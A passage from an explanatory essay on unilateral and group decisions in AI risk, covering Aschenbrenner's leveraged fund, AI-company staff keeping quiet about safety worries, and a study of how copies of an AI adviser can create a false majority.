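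Aschenbrenner then went to the other extreme. He started a fund that bet heavily on his view of AI, partly with borrowed money. According to Mowshowitz, its assets fell from $45 billion to $10 billion when lenders demanded more security and forced it to sell. Mowshowitz still thinks Aschenbrenner was right to trust his own analysis over the market's. Even if he was, borrowing so much left him unable to wait for the market to agree. The case shows how an irreversible commitment can lead to heavy losses even when the opinion behind it is good, though it isn't an example of the unilateralist's curse, because his own investors bore the losses.

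People inside the AI companies seem to have kept quiet about worries that many of them shared. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, notes that many researchers publicly echoed Jacob Coxon's concerns after he resigned from Anthropic. Some may have spoken up because of the breaches disclosed that summer, or stayed silent earlier to protect their jobs.

Critics also accuse the companies of too much independence. Members of a small group can defer to one another on everything and still act unilaterally toward the rest of the world. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) claims that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximize wellbeing regardless of who has it, might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. If he is right about even a few influential people, they don't share the public's aims, and asking one another for advice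 wouldn't correct their judgment. In the dispute over whether worried staff should quit, Vitalik Buterin similarly complained that the Bay Area's AI thinkers had moved from seeking broad coalitions to trusting a small one.

AI advice may make this harder to notice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that conformity pressure made people rely more on a panel of AI advisers, which improved their decisions when the advice was accurate. It also warns that people can mistake unanimity for reliability, and that anyone can copy an AI many times to create an artificial majority. A single dissenting adviser was enough to make participants reconsider. A group facing an irreversible decision could therefore have its members write down their views before consulting a model, and could count copies of the same model as one voice.
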